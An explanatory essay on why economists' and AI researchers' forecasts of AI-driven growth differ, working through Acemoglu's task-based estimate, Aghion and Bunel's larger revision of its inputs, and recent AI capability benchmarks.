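# Economists on AI Capabilities and AI Researchers on Economic Growth

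## The dispute and the two kinds of knowledge it needs

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers both publish forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth over the next decade or so, and the highest forecasts are about 300 times the lowest. Economists at universities, central banks and international organisations mostly expect a small gain, while people who build AI systems mostly expect a large one. Some of them think the economy will soon grow faster than it ever has. Any such forecast requires judgments about technology and about economies, and few forecasters have studied both.

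*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen published estimates, most between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. The lowest, 0.07 points, is from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points, and the bank Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5. An earlier version of the list, from October 2025, also covers people inside the AI industry, who mostly expect 3 to 30 points. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026), who doubt the high numbers, quote some prominent ones. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, of 30% and beyond.

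Some economists forecast faster growth from AI than some AI researchers do. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, co-wrote two of the highest academic estimates, 2.8 points with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson and 18 points with Donghyun Suh. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, expects US growth to stay near its current 2% a year.

Some of the largest numbers on Cunningham's list are also closer to answers to "what if" questions than to forecasts. Korinek and Suh get 18% from a scenario in which machines can do every task within 20 years. The 30% at the top of the list comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect that rate in the United States over the next ten years.

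### What the percentages mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and growth figures are normally adjusted for inflation. Gross world product is the total for all countries. An estimate of "1.5 points" means that a country that would have grown by 2% grows by 3.5% instead.

Yearly rates are hard to picture because they compound.

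| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Moll and Imas suggest starting from the last column by deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working back to the growth rate. Doubling its income takes 4.7% a year, which is more than twice the usual American rate, though it sounds unremarkable. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6.1% in each of the remaining ten. At the low end, an extra 0.1 percentage points a year for 15 years leaves a country about 1.5% richer than it would otherwise be.

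Double-digit growth means 10% a year or more, while explosive growth is much faster. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined it as 30% a year for the whole world, ten times the average since 1900. At that rate the world economy would double every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster. The threshold varies a little between authors. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu, used ten times the growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy took the past rate to be 2% per person, which puts the threshold at 20%, enough to produce about 90 years of progress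 in ten.

Double-digit and explosive growth should be distinguished because only the first has happened. China, South Korea and Singapore all achieved double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries, though the world as a whole never has. Amodei's 10 to 15% is double-digit growth and falls well short of explosive. Other statements are harder to classify, such as the advice from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would need only 15% a year.

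Many of the economists' figures measure total factor productivity (TFP), not GDP. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. In the usual notation, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is TFP. If AI lets the same people with the same equipment produce 1% more, A rises by 1%.

GDP then rises further because equipment earns more, so firms buy more of it. In the textbook version, where capital receives a third of income, output per worker eventually rises by 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times the gain in TFP. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a multiplier of about that size. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP likewise correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of output per worker.

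At the high end, GDP can grow without any growth in TFP. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, output grows by more than 30% a year while TFP stays flat, because investment keeps adding AI workers that cost little to run. So 0.07 points of TFP and 30% GDP growth are not directly comparable. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) has the same problem. Its headline number, a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars between the forecasts by 2035, comes from applying every rate to American GDP, including rates that were originally for world output or for productivity in 47 countries.

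A yearly figure may also not show whether the gain ever stops. Cunningham quotes a calculation by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that counts two effects. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and their work is 60% of the economy, output is 18% higher after ten years, and this effect then adds no further growth. But those workers also invent things, so the economists add another percentage point of growth every year indefinitely. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a 33% rise in productivity in their baseline without AI.

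### The links in a forecast

Suppose an AI system can do routine bookkeeping (a capability). Bookkeeping makes up, say, 2% of the cost of everything the country produces (the tasks affected). The system does it for 40% less (the cost saved), and after ten years half of firms have switched (adoption). Multiplying 2% by 40% by a half gives a saving of 0.4% of the whole economy's costs (aggregation). If AI can also do research, better technology arrives sooner and the calculation starts again from a higher level (feedback into research).

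Every forecast of growth from AI depends on those six links, whether or not the forecaster writes them down. Economists usually write down the middle ones. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, multiplies four numbers: the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. Aghion and Bunel's inputs for the first three are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times Acemoglu's. None of these differences is outlandish, but together they make the estimated gain in TFP ten times as large. The formula accounts for AI capability only through the choice of exposed tasks, and it leaves out feedback into research.

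Forecasts of explosive growth tend to focus on the two ends of the chain, capability and research, but they also depend on the steps in between. Davidson notes that AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including starting businesses and running factories, before growth could reach 30%.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, where they call growth predictions "joint forecasts" of capability and of its spread through the economy. They say capability is studied by computer scientists, who build benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and by the researchers who collect predictions about future systems. An economist can read a benchmark score as well as anyone, but without experience of how these systems are built, it is much harder to judge whether a failure on some task will last or will disappear with the next model.

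Aggregation is just as clearly a question for economists. They have national accounts, data on what industries buy from one another, and a long record of technologies that transformed one sector without much effect on the whole economy. The usual reason, which Clancy gives, is that if progress in a sector is explosive but demand for its product does not grow to match, the product becomes cheap and no longer makes up much of GDP. Someone who has watched AI transform programming has seen the progress but cannot tell from that how much it affects GDP.

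Adoption is mostly the economists' subject too. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), all at the US Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use was growing rapidly among firms and consumers, although most firms used it lightly or not at all and its effect on US productivity still looked small. Their evidence describes the recent past. Whether future AI will spread faster than earlier technologies, perhaps by doing some of the installation itself, depends partly on what it can do.

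For the other three links, the knowledge is either split between the two fields or held by neither. To say which tasks AI affects, a forecaster has to know what the systems can do, what people do at work, and how much of GDP that work accounts for. AI researchers have rules of thumb (the systems do better at short, text-based tasks with answers that are easy to check), while economists have ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. The cost saved is easier to measure, since a trial can compare workers with and without the tool. In one trial that Aghion and Bunel rely on, an AI assistant raised employees' productivity by 14% in the first month and by about 25% after three. But a trial measures only the system being tested, and a ten-year forecast depends on the savings from systems that do not exist yet.

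Feedback into research is the hardest link. Economists describe it with an idea production function, which Erdil and Besiroglu write as

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of technology. I is research effort, and the term A^(−φ) makes each advance harder than the one before. The economics literature provides an estimate for the United States of λ/φ ≈ 0.32, so research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology to keep technology's growth rate steady. That estimate describes research by people. How much of the effort AI could supply is a question for AI researchers, and nobody has data on whether the ratio would hold once AI supplied most of it.

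Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, arranged the available data in a similar order, from benchmarks through trials and adoption surveys to hiring and wages. He could name data sources for every step but few theories of how these measures should change as AI improves.

Opinions differ on which link contributes most to the gap between the forecasts. Cunningham attributes it to capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does too, largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and most economists do not. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap to the whole chain, from the range of tasks to the reorganisation of firms and the source of new ideas. Moll and Imas's position is hard to reconcile with the view that capability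 explains the whole gap. They accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but still think 4 to 5% annual growth is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than double-digit growth.

### Trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes people who are competent to judge questions in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack that competence. By competence he means having both enough of the relevant evidence and the skills to interpret it.

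In the dispute over growth, a trespass is a conclusion that depends on a link its author has no means to judge. An economist trespasses by making a ten-year growth forecast that holds only if AI stops improving, with no way to tell whether it will. An AI researcher trespasses by drawing a conclusion about GDP directly from a benchmark. Either conclusion is still a trespass if it proves right, because on Ballantyne's account a trespasser who reaches the truth does so by luck.

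Ballantyne objects to people confidently answering questions outside their field, but not to their investigating them. He also doesn't count conditional claims as trespassing. "If AI can profitably do 5% of tasks, TFP rises by this much" is a claim about economics, and an economist can defend it without knowing anything about AI. It becomes trespassing when the "if" is left out, often in a headline or table that someone else wrote.

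Borderline cases are common. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu admits to lacking the expertise to say whether rare earth metals could hold growth back, then calls such arguments weak until someone supplies more evidence. Asking for evidence is fair, but calling the arguments weak is also a judgment about them. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, would allow outsiders to make more such judgments than most philosophers do, provided they have relevant skills and evidence and a good sense of whom to defer to, and how.

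When a link in the argument falls outside both fields, neither field oversteps by estimating it, but the estimates should span a wide range. Clancy doubts that growth models can make strong quantitative forecasts so far outside historical experience. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but they don't have much confidence in that number for the same reason.

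Some people have both kinds of knowledge, or work closely with those who have the other kind. Epoch AI builds economic models and also studies trends in computing power. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, are mostly economists working inside Anthropic's research institute, near the people who build the systems. Their model calculates a path for GDP from a path for AI capability, and they present three scenarios without choosing between them. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year.

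## The calculation behind a modest forecast

Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest on Cunningham's list, is also the easiest to check because it is the product of four numbers. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI will add a total of at most 0.66% to American TFP over ten years. Most of the inputs come from other researchers' studies, so a reader can check what those researchers measured and which AI systems they had to work with.

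### Hulten's theorem

The calculation can be this short because of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity becomes slightly cheaper to carry out, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the saving times that activity's share of the economy. By this rule, the bookkeeping system described earlier, which saved 0.4% of the economy's costs, would raise TFP by 0.4%. For many tasks at once,

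Δ ln TFP = Σ χᵢ·πᵢ

where χᵢ is the share of task i in GDP and πᵢ is the proportional cost saving in that task.

The theorem lets a forecaster ignore much of what happens when bookkeeping gets cheaper. Firms move clerks to other work, prices change and customers buy different things. In a competitive economy these adjustments add almost nothing, because firms have already put workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them gains very little. The forecaster can also ignore whether AI takes over the bookkeeping or helps a clerk do it faster. The theorem assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a small change.

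Acemoglu applies it like this:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those in which AI pays for itself × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Out of every $100 of GDP, $20 comes from tasks that AI could do or help with, and AI would be worth paying for in tasks that account for $4.60 of that. Wages make up $2.46 of the $4.60, and the rest goes to equipment, buildings and other capital. AI saves 27% of the wages, or 66 cents. Spread over ten years, that adds a little under 0.07 percentage points to growth each year.

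### The studies behind the inputs

The 20% is based on exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so this judgment about capability came from people close to the technology. They started from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, they asked whether a language model could cut the time required by at least half without lowering the quality. The raters were the authors, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and an early version of GPT-4. The rating instructions described a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. The models available to the public at the time were from the GPT-3.5 family. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when the time savings would happen.

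"GPTs are GPTs" gives estimates that depend heavily on what counts as exposed. About 15% of tasks qualified with a chatbot alone, and between 47% and 56% did with extra software built around the language model. Acemoglu used a finer index from the same project, in which GPT-4 rated how much of each task AI could do, in steps of 25 percentage points. He set every task rated 50% or below to zero, so a task that AI could half do counted the same as one it couldn't do at all. He then weighted the remaining tasks by wages and got an exposed share of 20%.

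The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, meaning systems that inspect images, rather than language models. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified 414 tasks in American businesses that such a system could do and examined whether a firm would save money by building one. One example is a bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, but the baseline cost of developing a system was $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Across the economy, only 23% of the wages that firms paid for vision tasks were for work worth automating.

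Svanberg and colleagues wrote that 23% was the share "at today's costs". Their estimate used cloud computing prices from April 2023 and a network the size of VGG-19, an image-recognition model from 2014. Acemoglu describes 23% as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Both can be right only if costs stop falling. He left falling costs out of his main estimate because cheaper chips don't make programmers or data cheaper. That is a good reason to assume a smaller decline, but it doesn't justify assuming none. He also extends the figure from vision to all other AI, which he calls "not an innocuous step", and explains that he had no other source.

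The step matters because, in the 23% estimate, every firm pays for its own system. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if a single system could do each task for the whole country, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88% of the wages for vision work. They doubted that vision systems would reach that scale soon, since a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find cancer in ultrasound images, and selling one product to thousands of firms is slow and expensive. But they noted that language models adapt to new settings much better than vision models do, and that text is often cheaper to collect than images. Companies already sell language models as a shared service, so the bakery's $1.8 million is a poor guide to what a firm pays for one.

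For the third input, the 27% saving in labour costs, Acemoglu averaged two results. In an online experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), white-collar workers wrote press releases, short reports and similar pieces meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Those with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, finished 40% faster, and their work scored 18% higher on quality. The other result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. Novices and low-skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. (The final version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), reports 5,172 agents and a 15% average gain.) According to *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), an online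 summary of the study, the assistant was based on GPT-3 and the data begin in autumn 2020.

The average of two results as far apart as 40% and 14% isn't very firm. The effect may vary even within customer service, since a later field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), produced evidence that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents. Acemoglu supports his figure by noting that robots save about 30% of labour costs. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers set up a simple web server 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then based on a version of GPT-3. He thought the result would not carry over to other jobs because the task was narrow and the assistant's training data included many examples of it. All these systems are several generations older than the ones on sale in late 2026.

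The second and third inputs also measure different things, which newer models would not fix. Svanberg and colleagues asked when a machine could replace a person at a task, while the experiments measured how much faster a person works with a machine's help. The calculation therefore multiplies the share of tasks that firms could profitably hand over completely by the saving from handing over only part of the work. Correcting the mismatch in either direction would raise the estimate. Helping a person is probably worthwhile in far more than 23% of tasks, because it doesn't require a system that can work alone, and if AI takes over a task entirely, the saving in wages could be much larger than 27%.

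Acemoglu also tried other inputs. Including the Copilot experiment raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 0.89%. Raising the profitable share from 23% to 30%, which he associates with system costs falling by 10% a year, brings it to about 0.9%. He considers a 10% decline "quite aggressive", although it is the slowest of the three rates that Svanberg and colleagues simulated (10%, 20% and 50%). He writes that only a larger share of affected tasks would change the result much. The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024) reported that he said in July 2024 his view would change if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks. He estimates that AI affects 4.6% of tasks. Replacing that figure with 40% in his formula, with the same savings, gives a ten-year gain of 5.8%.

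### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that suit it. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple connection between action and outcome. Boiling an egg is easy in this sense, as is writing standard code, which can be tested by running it. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the right answer depends on the patient's history, there are many rare possibilities, and no large collection of confirmed diagnoses exists to learn from. An AI system can then only imitate what doctors usually do, so he expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor and to save little.

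To find out how many exposed tasks are hard, he and a research assistant sorted the verbs in the task descriptions into easy ones, such as "compute" and "transcribe", and hard ones, such as "diagnose" and "advise". They did the same for broader categories of work and labelled 500 tasks by hand. A statistical model then used all three sets of labels to classify the 4,089 exposed tasks. It put the probability of being easy at 98% for maintaining equipment service records and about 10% for interviewing credit card applicants. Weighted by wages, 72.6% of exposed work came out as easy.

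The saving on hard tasks is a guess, and he presents it as one. The experiments had shown savings of about 56% for simple programming, 40% for writing and 14% for customer support, which he takes to be in order of difficulty. Hard tasks should come lower still, so he took half of the last figure, 7%. After scaling by labour's share, the saving is 14.4% of total costs for easy tasks and 3.7% for hard ones:

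0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

Assuming smaller savings on hard tasks lowers the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 0.53%. If AI saved nothing on those tasks, the gain would still be about 0.48%. The distinction between easy and hard tasks has attracted a lot of attention, but it changes the total little. The argument that hard tasks will stay hard is also a claim about how AI systems learn, a subject on which economists have no special advantage, but the forecast would be nearly as low without it.

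### The same formula, ten times the result

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) accepted Acemoglu's formula but used different inputs. They estimated 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, about as much in one year as Acemoglu expects in ten. The MIT Stone Center's comparison shows where the difference comes from.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
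| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those in which AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, measured in logarithms because the estimates are products of several factors. Of the three sources Aghion and Bunel looked at, two put exposure at just under 20%, including one based on Eloundou and colleagues' data. The third, by Pizzinelli and colleagues, started from the abilities that jobs require instead of from lists of tasks, and found 60% for the United States. Aghion and Bunel used the 60% in their central estimate without explaining the choice. With 20% exposure and their other inputs unchanged, they would have got 0.23 points a year. So a large part of the disagreement is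 about how to define exposure, not how capable AI is.

Aghion and Bunel's reason for changing the second input is more convincing: Acemoglu's 23% assumes that costs do not fall for a decade. They took an estimate that computing gets about 22% cheaper each year, applied it to Svanberg and colleagues' projections, and got a profitable share of about 50% after ten years. But those projections are for the cost of the whole system, and computing is only one part of that. Even when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share reached just 49%, so cheaper computing alone would not raise it to 50%. Fifty per cent may still be too low for language models, because many firms can use the same model, but Aghion and Bunel do not make that argument.

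To estimate the saving in labour costs, Aghion and Bunel restored the Copilot experiment and used the customer-support agents' later gain of about 25%, which seems a better guide to a ten-year effect than the 14% average. Their estimate is the mean of 56%, 40% and 25%, or about 40%. The fourth difference, in labour's share, appears to be accidental. Aghion and Bunel write that they kept Acemoglu's value of 57%, but his published paper gives 53.5%.

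Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by setting every input to the lowest and then the highest value they considered. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of that range. Aghion and Bunel also tried a second method, which uses no task data and supposes that AI might raise productivity growth about as much as earlier technologies did. Electricity raised it by 1.3 points a year in Europe in the 1920s, and computers raised it by 0.8 points in the United States around 2000. Those figures are for output per worker, which includes the effect of added equipment. Multiplying the first method's 0.68 by the usual 1.5 for equipment gives about 1.0, which is between the two. The agreement is reassuring only to someone who already thinks AI is comparable to electricity or computers, and much of the dispute is about whether it is.

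### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks and products. His estimate covers only the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, starts from this list and considers the two he left out. Aghion and Bunel's larger estimate also omits those two, because changing the inputs to Acemoglu's calculation cannot add them.

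He has a reason for each omission, though some are better than others. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. Data from Eloundou and colleagues support this, since occupations with high exposure to robots tended to have low exposure to language models.

Leaving out new tasks and products matters more, because Acemoglu himself thinks they could bring larger gains than the savings he counts, as they did with electricity and the internet. He excludes them because they are hard to measure, because AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and because the best uses would require new policies and institutions. But the difficulty of measuring these gains isn't evidence that they are small. His point about AI companies is a prediction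 about what they will build over ten years, and he offers little evidence for it beyond his own earlier writing.

He adds that some new products would raise GDP while making people worse off. In one experiment, students would pay an average of $53 a month to stay on TikTok or Instagram while others used it, but they would also pay $19 a month to have everyone, including themselves, leave. He uses this to illustrate how AI could add 2% to GDP through manipulative products and cyberattacks while lowering welfare by 0.72%. This is a reasonable warning about GDP as a measure of welfare, but it has no bearing on how fast GDP will grow.

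Acemoglu defends leaving out AI-made discoveries in one sentence. After mentioning AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, he writes that large-scale advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Aghion and Bunel also leave discoveries out, but they conclude that their estimate may be too low as a result. Like Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, they expect automating production to raise growth only temporarily, whereas automating research could raise it permanently. They don't estimate the size of this second effect, partly because someone still has to test millions of AI-suggested materials in a laboratory. Models that include AI-driven research get their highest growth rates from it, so for anyone who expects AI to do much of the world's research, Acemoglu's forecast depends mostly on an assumption he defends in one sentence.

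Acemoglu's TFP formula leaves out capital accumulation, but he includes it when he converts TFP into GDP. If capital only keeps pace with output, his capital share of 43% makes the multiplier about 1.75 instead of 1.5. This gives a GDP gain of 1.16% over ten years, or 0.93% after the cut for hard tasks. If AI leads to as much investment as earlier automation did, the gain is 1.4 to 1.56%. He prefers the lower numbers because firms that use generative AI don't seem to need much new equipment. That reasoning leaves out what the developers of the models spend. He also points out that extra investment requires people to consume less, so the additional GDP overstates how much better off they are.

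His own equations also allow a more dramatic outcome. In his model, output can be turned into machines, and machines produce output. If machines were productive and cheap enough in enough tasks, this loop would sustain itself and output would become infinite. He assumes a condition that rules this out, as is normal when describing an economy like the present one, but the excluded case is close to what forecasters of explosive growth have in mind.

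Finally, Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. This hardly matters for a gain of 0.66%. But suppose AI could do every task at no cost. With labour's share at 57%, the formula gives a gain of 57% over the decade, or about 4.6% a year. That is the most it can give, so it can't produce double-digit annual growth, however capable its user thinks AI will become. Yet if costs really fell by 57%, the same spending would buy 2.3 times as much, a gain of more than 130%. How much of that the economy could obtain would depend on how easily the freed workers and machines could move to other uses, which a forecaster using the theorem can ignore when the change is small.

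Acemoglu writes that the possibility of AI transforming the economy "cannot be completely ruled out", but that there is no evidence of it so far and his paper doesn't address it. The work he cites for the lack of evidence is from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He also has reasons to think his estimate is too high, since reorganising firms around a new technology is slow and costly, and fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. Those are good reasons to call 0.66% an upper bound on the savings he counted, but not on what AI will add to growth, because the new products and discoveries he left out could add more than everything he included.

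## What economists assume about AI capability

Anyone who uses Acemoglu's formula has to decide how capable AI will be during the forecast period. Few economists study that question themselves, so most assume an answer.

The simplest assumption is that AI stays as good as it was when researchers collected the data. Acemoglu makes this assumption in his forecast, and several forecasts on Cunningham's list rely on it too. Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund used nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu for Europe: 19.9% of tasks exposed, 23% of those automated and a 27% saving. They looked five years ahead instead of ten because the method doesn't capture any longer-run transformation. The shorter period is sensible because it gives AI less time to improve beyond the assumed level. Goldman Sachs instead assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty.

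Other forecasters extrapolate from earlier technologies. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with the speed at which businesses adopted the commercial web and cloud computing, which it considers comparable technologies. In its projection, which runs to 2075, the saving in labour costs grows from about 25% to 40% over several decades, but only 23% of exposed tasks ever become worth automating. The 23% figure is based on the cost of an image-recognition system in 2023.

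Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, treats the productivity gains from computers as close to an upper limit for AI. American output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and Frey thinks we would be lucky to see AI match even that short boom. Frey argues that AI automates a different kind of work from the computer and the internet, and creates a bottleneck that those tools mostly avoided. The forecast doesn't rest on AI being weak, so better AI would not by itself refute it.

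Acemoglu divides tasks into those that are easy to learn and those that are hard, and assumes fast progress on the first group and little on the second. *Power and Progress*, his earlier book with the economist Simon Johnson, contains a similar idea. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Gans quotes their reasoning that people have built up skills over centuries, and that much of what they know depends on context and is hard to transfer to a machine. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore expected "so-so automation", which replaces workers without doing the job much better, like a bad self-checkout kiosk. Gans objected that programmers were already up to 50% more productive with Copilot, and that firms would not go through a difficult reorganisation for a technology that was only slightly better.

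Finally, many economists treat AI as an ordinary new technology, though perhaps a very important one. Carollo and colleagues class it as a general purpose technology, the kind that raises productivity for many years, because it spreads widely, leads to related inventions and keeps improving. This category allows for better AI, but it was designed for tools that people use. A system that could do a whole job, or design its own successor, would meet the same three criteria, so the label wouldn't distinguish it from a tool.

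### What AI could do by late 2026

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time on 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025).

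Newer scores rank models against one another, so they don't show how a model compares with a professional. In *GDPval-AA v2.1*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' own version of GDPval, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points and Muse Wonder Full has 1857. These are Elo scores, as in chess, and on the usual Elo scale a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. GDPval's tasks also come with full instructions and end with a finished piece of work, so the test leaves out working out what a client wants, responding to feedback and all physical labour.

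The Remote Labor Index is harder because it uses whole freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values the 240 projects at $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

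The Center capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, a quarter of the average price. When the system succeeds, the saving could therefore be well above Acemoglu's 27%, although someone still has to check the work. The index counts only complete successes, so it measures how often AI can replace a freelancer. It scores partial help, such as a floor plan that spares an architect half the work, as a failure.

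METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that AI can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task and runs each model on the same tasks about eight times. It then fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at any task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 (early 2025). *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expects the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

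A 50% success rate is a low standard for most paid work. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has only a two-hour horizon at 80%.

The estimates for long tasks are also rough. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the plausible range was 2.3 times the central estimate. The latest result in Poleg's chart in *The Task Horizon* is from April 2026, so the series doesn't yet cover models from late 2026.

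Time horizons also don't carry over to other kinds of work. When the Center for AI Safety applied the same analysis to freelance projects, success did not fall as the projects got longer. AI could take minutes to finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. AI Frontiers considers this unevenness one of the main sources of disagreement about growth, because forecasters differ on whether it is temporary.

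Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on business workflows, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 67%. GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor on long office assignments, although its work was less well presented.

Progress has been fastest in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which the best score was about 5% in July 2025. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. This work isn't a large part of GDP, but it matters for forecasts mainly because mathematics is research, and Acemoglu's estimate leaves out what AI might add to research.

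### How the assumptions held up

The least accurate assumption has been that AI capability would stay fixed. The writing tasks behind Acemoglu's estimate took at most half an hour. Within about two years, models were completing half of software tasks several times that long, and the economist Bryan Caplan had lost a bet on how soon AI would do well on his exams. Penn Wharton's assumption that savings would rise was better than assuming a constant 27%, but the share of tasks for which AI is profitable has probably risen too.

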